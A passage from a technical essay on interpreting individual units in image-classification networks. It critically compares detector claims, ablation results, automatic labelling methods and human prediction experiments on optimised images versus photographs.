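Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but also more of everything else. The best compromise for this unit gives an informedness of 0.82. Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of the photographs above that threshold do not show monarchs. Their own counts put the figure slightly lower:

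- The 72 monarchs with no activation leave at most 1,169 above the threshold, a recall of 0.942.
- An informedness of 0.82 then means a false-alarm rate of at most 0.942 − 0.82 = 0.122.
- There are 720,295 other photographs, so at most about 87,900 of them are above the threshold.
- The share without monarchs is therefore at most 87,900 / (87,900 + 1,169), or 98.7 per cent.

A lower recall would make this share even smaller. Just over 99 per cent of the photographs that activate the unit at all show something else, which matches the published figure, so the figure may have come from that count. Gale and colleagues also give "over 99 per cent" for another monarch unit, whose informedness is 0.91. Even if that unit fired on every monarch, the share could not exceed about 98 per cent.

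The figure of over 99 per cent is the share of photographs making the unit fire that do not show monarchs. Gale and colleagues define the false-alarm rate differently in their methods, as the share of non-monarch photographs that make the unit fire, which is at most 12 per cent here. The first figure depends heavily on how rare monarchs are. Only one photograph in 581 shows a monarch, so a random selection would be 99.8 per cent other things. If half the photographs showed monarchs, the same unit with the same threshold would be right about 89 per cent of the times it fired. With ImageNet's proportions, it would have to fire on fewer than one in 600 of the other photographs to be right more often than wrong.

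*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparable unit as an object detector. Unit 150 of a VGG network trained on scenes responds to aeroplanes, although no training label named them. A simple threshold on this unit separates ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall and the share of other photographs correctly left out, so it equals (1 + informedness) / 2. The monarch unit has a higher balanced accuracy, 91 per cent, but Gale and colleagues do not call it an object detector.

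The denial is reasonable if "detector" means a unit whose activation alone is enough to tell whether a monarch is present. The best hidden unit by that standard was fc7.255, and only 8 per cent of the monarch photographs activated it more strongly than every non-monarch photograph did.

Gale and colleagues also examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. In one GoogLeNet layer, 25 units had passed the 0.04 cut-off, and the highest number of bus photographs in any unit's top 100 was 58. The unit with the highest IoU had none, which is strong evidence against its label, at least on ImageNet photographs. The evidence is less clear for the unit with 58, because only 0.3 per cent of the test photographs showed buses, so 58 is almost 200 times the number expected by chance.

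### Whether people can name the optimised images

Gale and colleagues then tested whether optimised images reveal objects. They used an image generator to produce 100 pictures for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and showed each set to five or six people. Participants said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. The table shows how often at least 80 per cent of participants said yes. For those units, it also shows how often their name matched the class of the top photograph and how often it matched the class with the highest average activation.

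| Layer | Units with a clear object (%) | Name matched top photograph (%) | Name matched highest-average class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 4.3 | 34.1 | 0 |
| fc6 | 3.1 | 23.3 | 18.9 |
| Output | 59.3 | 95.4 | 94.6 |

Under 5 per cent of the hidden units passed, but the rest may still have clear preferences. Participants were told to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a perfect curve or fur detector would fail. The test also misses some units that respond to objects. About 40 per cent of the output units failed even though each stands for a known class, perhaps because the generator drew some classes badly. The true share of hidden units that respond to objects is therefore probably higher than 5 per cent, though the gap between hidden and output units is too large to be an artefact of the method.

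The scores can diverge widely, as they did for unit conv5.183. Everyone who saw its optimised images recognised an object and labelled it "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever. But the ImageNet class with the highest average activation was "monitor", which covers screens.

A unit can have its highest activations for one class but its highest average activation for another. Suppose a unit has an activation of 50 for one retriever photograph in ten and zero for the others, an average of 5. If it has an activation of 6 for every monitor photograph, monitors have the higher average even though retrievers fill the list of top photographs. The label "dogs" would then be a fair description of what excites the unit most, but a poor guide to what usually activates it.

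### Detecting a feature without detecting a class

The monarch unit may detect an orange surface with black veins rather than monarchs themselves. This pattern is common in photographs of monarchs but absent when the wings are closed or out of view. If so, the unit's lack of response to 72 photographs would not be a failure, and neither would its responses to other things with the same pattern. A wheel detector would likewise have poor recall for cars photographed from the front.

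Gale and colleagues partly agree. They think fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes, and they object mainly to calling the unit an object detector. Labelling the unit with a feature instead of a class would resolve most of the disagreement.

However, if "the feature" in this reply simply means whatever makes the unit fire, no photograph could count against the label. To test the label, someone would have to define the feature in advance and sort photographs by it without seeing the activations, as Cammarata did with curves. The new label would also fail if the unit did not fire for many monarchs with their orange wings in full view. The same applies to "dog head", although a dog head is easier to check by eye than a breed.

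### What happens when a unit is removed

None of these scores shows whether the network uses the unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, investigated this by ablating units one at a time and comparing the loss in performance with each unit's mean selectivity. If the network relies mostly on selective units, removing them should reduce performance most.

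Morcos and colleagues found that removing units that were more selective for a class did not generally damage a network more. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In an ImageNet ResNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units, including activation maximisation, "may be misleading". They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, so the result might not hold for units that respond to wheels or fur.

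Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but found that it can greatly reduce accuracy on individual classes. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

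Overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so a 23-point drop in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and more than half the units in conv5 caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed.

Picking the worst of 365 results will always produce some large drops, so a comparison is essential. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, which harmed the worst-hit classes less than removing units did. They also found that a unit's selectivity predicts how much its removal harms the worst-hit class, but not the overall damage. In an ImageNet network, removing a wheel unit did the most harm to classes where wheels are an important part, which fits the idea that units detect features shared by several classes.

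Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from their scene network. The four most important units for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how accurately the network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Units in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for ski resorts (%) |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 |
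| Without the 4 most important | 64.0 |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5 |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7 |

Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all scene classes only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training photographs and measured the loss of accuracy on new ones, so the result does not come from selecting units on the test photographs. Removing the 20 units most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent, averaged over all 365 classes. Units that mattered to many classes matched human concepts better than units that mattered to one class or none.

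This answers the strongest reading of Morcos and colleagues, that readable units may be irrelevant, but leaves open whether a network needs such units to learn. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation cannot settle that question because it tests only the finished network, and that redundancy between units can make even its direct results misleading. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important early in training.

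### Labels written by programs

Network Dissection can use only concepts that someone has already marked in images. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) avoids most of that work by using CLIP, the network that matches images with text. It takes a list of candidate words and a set of photographs, and calculates

P(i, j) = Iᵢ · Tⱼ

where Iᵢ is CLIP's summary of photograph i and Tⱼ its summary of word j. A high value means that the word fits the photograph. The program also records the unit's average activation for each photograph and chooses the word whose column of P follows those activations most closely.

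Suppose a unit has activations of 8, 6 and 0 for photographs of a beagle, a pug and a car. If CLIP scores the same photographs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for "dog" and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 for "vehicle", the unit gets the label "dog", because the "dog" scores match its activations better. Nobody has to outline objects in the photographs, but the label must come from the method's word list, and CLIP's mistakes carry over to the labels.

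MAIA, an AI system that runs experiments on units, writes its own descriptions, starting from the top-activating photographs. A version of its instructions in *AnyBottle* (2026) lets it skip the experiments if the photographs already seem decisive, so the label is then based only on those photographs. The instructions also warn MAIA not to include the dogs and cats from their programming examples in a label unless the unit's own photographs show them. Without such a warning, an AI system might label a unit as responding to dogs because its instructions mention them.

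*LINE* uses a simpler loop. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, including the five that best match the unit. A language model proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model receives the scores and proposes another concept, usually ten times. For one unit, the loop moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly. On average, a quarter of the final labels came from the language model, so a fixed list would have missed them.

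### Two checks on the scores

A score is useful only if it falls when the label gets worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this into two tests of the scores themselves:

- **Missing labels:** delete the concept from half of the images that show it, chosen at random. The concept is now too narrow.
- **Extra labels:** add the concept to random images until twice as many have it. The concept is now too broad.

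A score passes if it drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of units in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from image and language models and on ideal units that match a concept perfectly.

The monarch unit shows why many scores fail. At the threshold with a recall of 0.942 and a false-alarm rate of 0.122, deleting half the monarch labels leaves recall unchanged and adds about 600 false alarms to the existing 88,000. Informedness falls by only about 0.0007, but precision among the top images drops from 59 in 60 to about 30 in 60.

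With extra labels, precision stays the same because the top 60 photographs still contain 59 monarchs. But the unit fires on few of the 1,241 randomly labelled photographs, so recall falls to 0.53 and informedness to 0.41.

The table gives the main results. Oikarinen and colleagues use the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. Here, both words have the meanings given above.

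| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1, AUPRC |
| Fail with missing labels, so favour narrow labels | Recall, informedness (as balanced accuracy), difference in average activation, AUC as *LINE* uses it |
| Fail with extra labels, so favour broad labels | Precision among the top images, correlation measured on top images plus a random sample |
| Fail both tests | Plain accuracy, rank correlation |

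F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and AUPRC summarises the two over all thresholds. AUC here is the probability that a random image of the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. Two further scores gave borderline results. Rare concepts caused most of the failures, because a score that weights every image equally barely changes when only a few images change.

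Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose meaning they already knew, such as output units, to see which ranked the correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1. IoU and F1 reached 0.81, and precision among the top images reached 0.67.

A score should at least pass both tests. IoU passes because it falls when a label gets worse, but this does not justify accepting a unit at an IoU of 0.04. A picture generated from the prompt "beagle" is not also labelled "dog", "fur" or "animal", so scores that rely on such pictures tend to favour narrow labels.

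### How accurate automatic labels are

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used correlation to compare five labelling methods. They tested the methods on 100 random units from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. For every label, two people judged whether the concept was present in each of 90 ImageNet photographs. The researchers chose mostly photographs likely to affect the correlation, then corrected for that choice, which cut the number of judgements needed by a factor of about 30.

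Linear Explanations did best, with an average correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect had 0.16, and MAIA and two others had about 0.12. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so even 0.19 corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation.

Rater errors make the labels look somewhat worse than they are. Raters erred about 13 per cent of the time. If 10 photographs in 1,000 show a concept, a person with that error rate will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the problem by combining the ratings with the output of SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, but could not remove it.

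They think Linear Explanations did best because it fits a label to the whole range of activations, while the other methods focus on the strongest activations. It can also describe a unit as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, although the comparison with human raters allowed only one concept per unit. MAIA's descriptions were sometimes very accurate but varied more in quality. Labelling 100 units with MAIA cost $65 for the ResNet and $116 for the transformer. About 10 of the ResNet units and about 20 of the transformer units needed a second run because the first produced no description.

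*LINE* has the newest results, from 2026, and they show how much the choice of score matters. On ResNet-50, generated pictures of the labelled concept almost always excited the unit more than control images did, giving *LINE* an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. But the labels predicted very little about how the unit responds to real photographs, where their correlation with its activations was only 0.08, compared with 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect. Part of the high AUC came from using the same image generator for the search and the test, since the AUC fell when *LINE* searched with a different one.

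The correlations in the two studies are hard to reconcile. Both tested CLIP-Dissect on the same ResNet-50 layer with SigLIP as the judge, but Oikarinen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 and *LINE* reports 0.03. CLIP-Dissect also scored higher than another method, Describe-and-Dissect, in the earlier study but lower in the later one. The two groups may have converted SigLIP's output into a measure of the concept differently, and *LINE* used only 100 units. The ranking of the methods remains uncertain until someone tests them all under the same conditions, but both studies found low correlations for every single-concept label they tested.

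## Testing whether the pictures let people predict the unit

Researchers can also test an optimised image without first agreeing on a written label for the feature it shows. If the image explains what excites a unit, someone who has studied the image should be able to predict which of two new photographs will excite the unit more. Researchers can check the prediction against the unit's activations, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

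Asking people to predict a unit's response is a stricter test than asking whether a picture makes sense to them. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students looked at pictures for individual features and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. A student who sees a dog where the unit detects three dark spots will answer "yes". A prediction test can expose that mistake if it includes photographs for which "dog" and "three dark spots" lead to different predictions.

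Explanations of features in language models are now usually judged by prediction too. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces the practice to a 2023 system from OpenAI, which scored a written explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to simulate a feature's activity.

### Optimised images against photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on hidden units. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1, and on the other side, nine that activated it least. They had to choose which of two photographs, shown between the two sets, also strongly activated the channel. The references were either photographs or optimised images made with the 2017 recipe. The researchers used activations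 from before the ReLU, so the weakest images had strongly negative values rather than zeros.

The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people. It covered 80 channels and varied the number of reference images. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the first experiment online with some of the same channels.

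| Experiment | People | References | Correct with optimised images (%) | Correct with photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82 | 92 |
| Second | 23 | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72 | 91 |
| Second | 23 | 1 strong | 65 | 73 |
| Online | 260 | 9 strong, 9 weak | 65 | 84 |

People in the first experiment scored close to chance without reference images, so optimised images do carry information. But people did better every time with photographs, which also made their answers about 3.7 seconds faster in the first experiment. The results for optimised images vary a lot, and 82 per cent is the highest of the three figures for nine strong and nine weak images.

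Experts did no better than lay people. Participants also did not differ significantly in how well they did on randomly chosen channels and on ones hand-picked for their readable pictures, which is mildly reassuring about published examples. However, only nine channels were hand-picked, and when Borowski and colleagues pooled the results for both kinds of reference, participants did slightly better on the hand-picked ones (p = 0.035).

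Averages obscure large differences between channels. For one channel, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimised images, but nine did with photographs. For another, it was the other way round. This is a good reason to look at both kinds of picture.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage, because the references and the correct answer are both top-activating photographs. If a unit responds to dogs and its top photographs also contain tennis balls, a participant can choose correctly by matching the balls. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural images. This is a fair reply if the aim is to predict the unit's behaviour, but the experiment can't show whether participants know what causes the activation.

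Optimised images also produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs did. The researchers tried stopping the optimisation once the activations matched, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable features.

### Extreme photographs and answers by elimination

Borowski and colleagues made the task easy because they wanted to find out how helpful the pictures could be at best. The weak photograph in each pair came from the 20, out of 50,000, that activated the channel least, and the strong one came from those ranked 91st to 110th from the top, so a vague idea of the feature is enough to tell them apart.

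Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made the task harder for two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the same kind of references but took the photographs in the question from less extreme parts of the activation range, starting at the 99th percentile, which only about 12,800 of ImageNet's training photographs exceed. Even so, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with optimised images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where they used only photographs as references.

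A possible objection is that a unit's moderate activations may have a different cause from its strongest ones, in which case no one could predict them from the references. Zimmermann and colleagues checked 15 InceptionV1 units and found that each unit's activations formed a single smooth peak, with no separate cluster of strong ones. This doesn't rule out different causes, since cats and cars could excite a unit to overlapping degrees and together produce a single peak. If the objection is right, it is also a serious limitation of the pictures, because most of a unit's activations are moderate.

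People can also find the right answer without knowing what excites the unit. If all the weak references show corn and one of the two photographs does too, the other must be correct. Some of Borowski's participants said they used this strategy. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this strategy helps by replacing the nine strong references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

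An accuracy of 80 per cent is therefore less impressive than it looks. But elimination does not explain why photographs beat optimised images, because photographs also did better when Borowski's participants saw no weak references. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a similar weakness in automated tests for language models, where shortcuts can inflate an explanation's score.

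### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

*Feature Visualization* suggests that optimised images help people tell what causes an activation from what merely appears alongside it. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2021. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each of two copies. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

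The test covered 18 channels of InceptionV1, with ten photographs for each. Of the 323 crowdworkers who took part, the analysis includes 250, divided equally between five kinds of reference:

| References | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | about 68 |
| Photographs, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or a mixture of photographs and optimised images | 66 to 67 |
| None | 60 |

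People were right 60 per cent of the time without reference images because units often respond to the main object in a photograph. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would have been right 63 per cent of the time, and so would always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area. People shown optimised images therefore did only about five percentage points better than these simple rules. Carelessness among the crowdworkers is unlikely to explain the small improvement, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

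These results are evidence against the claim that people learn more about causes from optimised images than from photographs. The optimised images may still contain causal information that participants couldn't interpret. The experiment could also have missed an advantage of about five points for optimised images, because each average is uncertain by three or four points.

Another reply is that one large patch cannot separate features that are close together. The square covers 40 per cent of the image's width and 16 per cent of its area. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes, and the photograph shows a dog on a lawn. A square over the head hides the eyes, snout and ears, and a square over the lawn hides none of them. Someone who wrongly thinks that the unit detects snouts will still choose correctly, so a picture that isolates the eyes gives no advantage.

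Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed patch limits the precision of the test. The reply weakens their result as evidence about fine distinctions, but it is not evidence that optimised images help with those either. A researcher could test this by covering only the eyes in one copy and only the snout in the other. The later user studies of MACO and VITAL used the original task with its large squares, so they do not answer the question.

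Participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. In some pairs the difference was small, so a wrong answer on one of them is only weak evidence that the picture was unhelpful.

### Whether larger or newer networks are easier to read

If units respond to several unrelated things because a network has too few units, larger networks might be easier to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2023 by applying Borowski's task to nine networks, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. For the main comparison, the researchers chose 84 random units per network and had 30 people judge each unit. The whole project collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

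With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder. Optimised images helped less than photographs in all seven networks tested with both. The researchers did not test optimised images on the two transformers because the method did not produce coherent images for them.

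A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples had more helpful optimised images than an ordinary ResNet-50. This supports the idea that the noise in optimised images is related to adversarial examples.

Dravid and colleagues later found that some units are purer in larger networks and others are less pure, which fits the lack of improvement. A random sample contains both kinds, so the two trends could largely cancel out.

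However, small differences between networks are not reliable. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and a vision transformer 80 per cent. If we subtract the scores that Colin and colleagues found people could achieve with uninformative references, ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 26, which reverses the order. But each baseline is uncertain by about two points, and the original scores also have errors, so the new order is not reliable either.

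Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks, using sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine top-activating photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

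For the clicking task, let p be the share of the new photograph's heatmap that lies below the value at the clicked point, and m the share that lies below the heatmap's average. The score is

0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m
0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

If 70 per cent of the map is below average, a click on a point with a higher value than 85 per cent of the map scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but that is the score for a point of average value. Random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the fraction of the map below average. This is 0.40 in the example and lower for features confined to a small area.

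A transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86 out of 100. Four networks of similar size with other kinds of training scored between 71 and 80. A network's performance on practical tasks did not predict its score. People were most confident about features from DINOv2, even though it had the lowest clicking score, so their confidence was a poor guide. Everyone saw photographs and optimised images together, so the experiment does not show which of the two helped.

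### Replacing the participants with a program

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated Borowski's task. Their program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people. For a photograph q, it calculates

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

It does this for the strongly activating photograph q⁺ and the weakly activating photograph q⁻, and estimates the probability of a correct choice as

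P = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The average of P over 20 pairs of photographs is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

The paper gives α as 0.16. Multiplying by 0.16 could never produce a score above 0.66, because similarities lie between −1 and 1. The published scores reach 0.99, so the program presumably divides by 0.16. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. The bracket is (0.5 − 0.3) + (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.3, and P = σ(0.3/0.16) = 0.87.

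The score agrees well with people's results in the 2023 data, with a correlation of 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single units. For single units, random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect score to about 0.82. To test the score's predictions, the researchers selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in both InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50, then tested 236 people on them. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worst on the low-scoring ones.

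Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The 2023 study had found no such relationship with photographs as references, but it compared only nine networks.

The score also changes during training. In a ResNet-50, it rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training photographs, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, then replaces them with more complex ones. A high score may therefore just mean that a unit detects something simple. Even before training, the units scored above chance, apparently because many responded to colour.

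The program never receives a label, so a high score cannot confirm that a label is correct. The top photographs of unit D, the invented detector of three dark spots, all show dogs' faces and look alike, so D would score well even though "dog face" is the wrong description. The formula can also give a high score when the program identifies q⁺ only by ruling out q⁻. If q⁺ were equally similar to both sets of references and Δ(q⁻) were −0.3, P would still be 0.87. The researchers warn that networks designed to achieve high scores could remain just as hard to understand.

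### Running the test on other units

To make a claim about a whole layer, a researcher should pick its units at random, before looking at their pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues used a pilot study to calculate how many units they needed. Accuracy in the pilot varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, so they needed 86 units from each network to reliably detect a 10-point difference between two networks. They used 84, because 84 units with 30 answers each make 2,520 answers, or exactly 40 from each of 63 people.

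Thirty answers are too few to judge one unit precisely. If the true accuracy is 80 per cent, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073

so the measured accuracy could easily be anywhere between 66 and 94 per cent. For a claim about a single unit such as 4b:409, 200 answers would reduce the standard error to about 3 points. They should cover many different photographs, because 200 answers about one pair mostly show how hard that pair is.

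The photographs in the questions must be new, so the researcher should set them aside before choosing the references or thinking of a label. No participant should see the same unit twice. It also helps to check that the references and the correct answers rarely belong to the same ImageNet class. Otherwise people can match one beagle with another without learning anything about the unit.

The test needs a baseline without references. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as

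P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

For optimised images in the 2021 occlusion test, this is 0.68 − 0.60 = 0.08. If the test includes weak references, another group should see them beside uninformative photographs from the middle of the ranking, to measure how much elimination helps. A further group should see top-activating photographs, since an optimised image that does no better than these adds little. Each group needs different people, because people may remember references they have already seen.

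Online participants also need practice questions and a few questions with obvious answers, and the researcher should decide in advance the rules for excluding people. In the 2023 study, 43 per cent of the answers failed the checks, some only because the participant had taken part before. The study cost about $12,000, and testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units in the same way would cost about $25,000.

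Finally, many of the pairs should come from the middle of the activation range. This takes some care with units that usually output zero, such as the curve unit 3b:379, because two photographs from the middle of the range would both give zero. For such a unit, the researcher can use photographs that activate it weakly or moderately, or compare the values before the ReLU. Reporting accuracy separately for small and large differences in activation makes the results easier to interpret.

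People can also estimate activations directly. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants named a feature from five top-activating images and then rated its activation in other images as low, medium or high. This gives more detail than a choice between two photographs, but participants took 25 minutes on average to complete two features.

Pairs are most informative when rival labels predict different answers. For unit D, one photograph could show a teddy bear facing the camera (activation 8) and the other a terrier in profile with only one eye visible (activation 2). Someone who has learned "dog face" from the pictures will wrongly choose the terrier, while someone who has learned "three dark spots" will choose the bear.

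## Whether an optimised image shows how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs

People who have studied a unit's optimised images can predict its response to photographs better than chance, but not as well as people who have studied photographs. One possible reason is that an optimised image excites the unit through different earlier units than photographs do. A late unit depends on thousands of earlier ones, and many patterns of activity among them could excite it equally. If an image raises the beagle logit through units that hardly respond to photographs of beagles, it is poor evidence of how the network recognises beagles.

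### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, devised a check for this problem. They applied it to output units of InceptionV1, because the training labels establish what each of those units should respond to. The check works as follows:

1. Pick ten of the 1,000 classes at random and optimise ten images for each class unit with the 2017 method.
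2. Collect ImageNet photographs that the network did not train on, and discard any that it misclassifies.
3. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in every layer.
4. In each layer, calculate how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and an optimised image of the same class.

The measure of similarity is rank correlation. It is 1 if two images put a layer's activations in the same order from weakest to strongest, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Geirhos and colleagues then rescaled the result for each layer:

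scaled similarity = (r_optimised − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Suppose the correlation in some layer is 0.50 between photographs of the same class, 0.30 between photographs of different classes and 0.32 between an optimised image and photographs of its class. The scaled similarity is then (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1. A value of 1 means that the optimised image matches photographs of its class as well as they match one another, and 0 means that it matches them no better than photographs of other classes do.

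By the researchers' count, InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, with up to 802,816 activations each. Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used a sample.

The scaled similarity was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activity for an optimised cat image resembled the activity for cat photographs no more than the activity for photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

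A mismatch in the earliest layers would be unsurprising, since an optimised image can have odd colours and edges and still show a cat. A mismatch in the middle layers would matter more, because many units there respond to parts of objects. If the image contains a cat's paws and ears, the units for paws and ears should respond to it.

Ordinary unfamiliarity can't explain the low values for optimised images. After a reviewer suggested that the values might only reflect how much these images differ from the training photographs, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated both ends of the scale with less familiar photographs. They used ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs of ImageNet's classes and on which standard networks lose roughly 10 to 15 per cent accuracy, and NINCO, which contains only classes that ImageNet lacks. Except in the last few layers, two unfamiliar photographs of one class still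 produced much more similar activity than a photograph and an optimised image did. However, optimised images may differ from the training photographs far more than anything in NINCO does.

*Feature Accentuation* reports a similar comparison, in which accentuated photographs did much better than images optimised from noise. When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the image close to the original photograph, the similarity fell towards that of ordinary optimised images, even though the search still began with a photograph. The mismatch therefore seems to come from leaving the search unconstrained rather than from gradient ascent itself.

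Görgün and colleagues found a related problem in a different network. For five breeds of dog, they plotted activations from the layer before the output on a two-dimensional map. The photographs formed five clusters, but the images made with the 2017 method all fell in one spot, away from every cluster. Such maps distort distances, so the size of the gap means little. But the optimised images for the five breeds evidently produced similar activations in that layer, which fits ResNet50's failure to recognise most of its own optimised images.

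### What the low similarity means

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how neural networks process natural images. Their experiment covers one network, ten of its output units and one way of making the images, which is too little to support such a broad conclusion. A hidden unit such as 4b:409 has fewer layers below it, and its optimised image might be a better or worse guide to how it processes photographs. A researcher could test this by running the same check on the layers below the unit, using its top-activating photographs in place of a class.

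The comparison also treats every position in a channel separately. The largest layer's 802,816 activations come from 64 channels of 112 by 112 positions each. Suppose a channel has only four positions and responds to eyes. An eye at the top left gives 5, 0, 0, 0, and the same eye at the bottom right gives 0, 0, 0, 5. The channel's average is the same, but the rank correlation between the two images is −0.33. Photographs of one class also differ in layout, which lowers the upper end of the scale. But photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, while optimised images often fill the frame with copies of a pattern. Averaging each channel over its positions before the comparison would show how much of the mismatch is due to layout.

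An image can also score low because it leaves out something irrelevant. Most photographs of cows include grass, so activity in grass units makes these photographs more similar to one another. An optimised image of a cow without grass would lack that activity, although leaving out the grass would be an advantage if the class unit ignores it. Geirhos and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which a unit responds only to grass but its optimised image passes because it shows a realistic cow in a meadow. They therefore call the check necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy image, though the example of the cow without grass suggests that it may not be strictly necessary.

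None of this is evidence that optimised images work like photographs in the middle layers. Top-activating photographs pass the check automatically because they are photographs, so they have an advantage that doesn't depend on how well anyone interprets them.

### What the extremes reveal about the values in between

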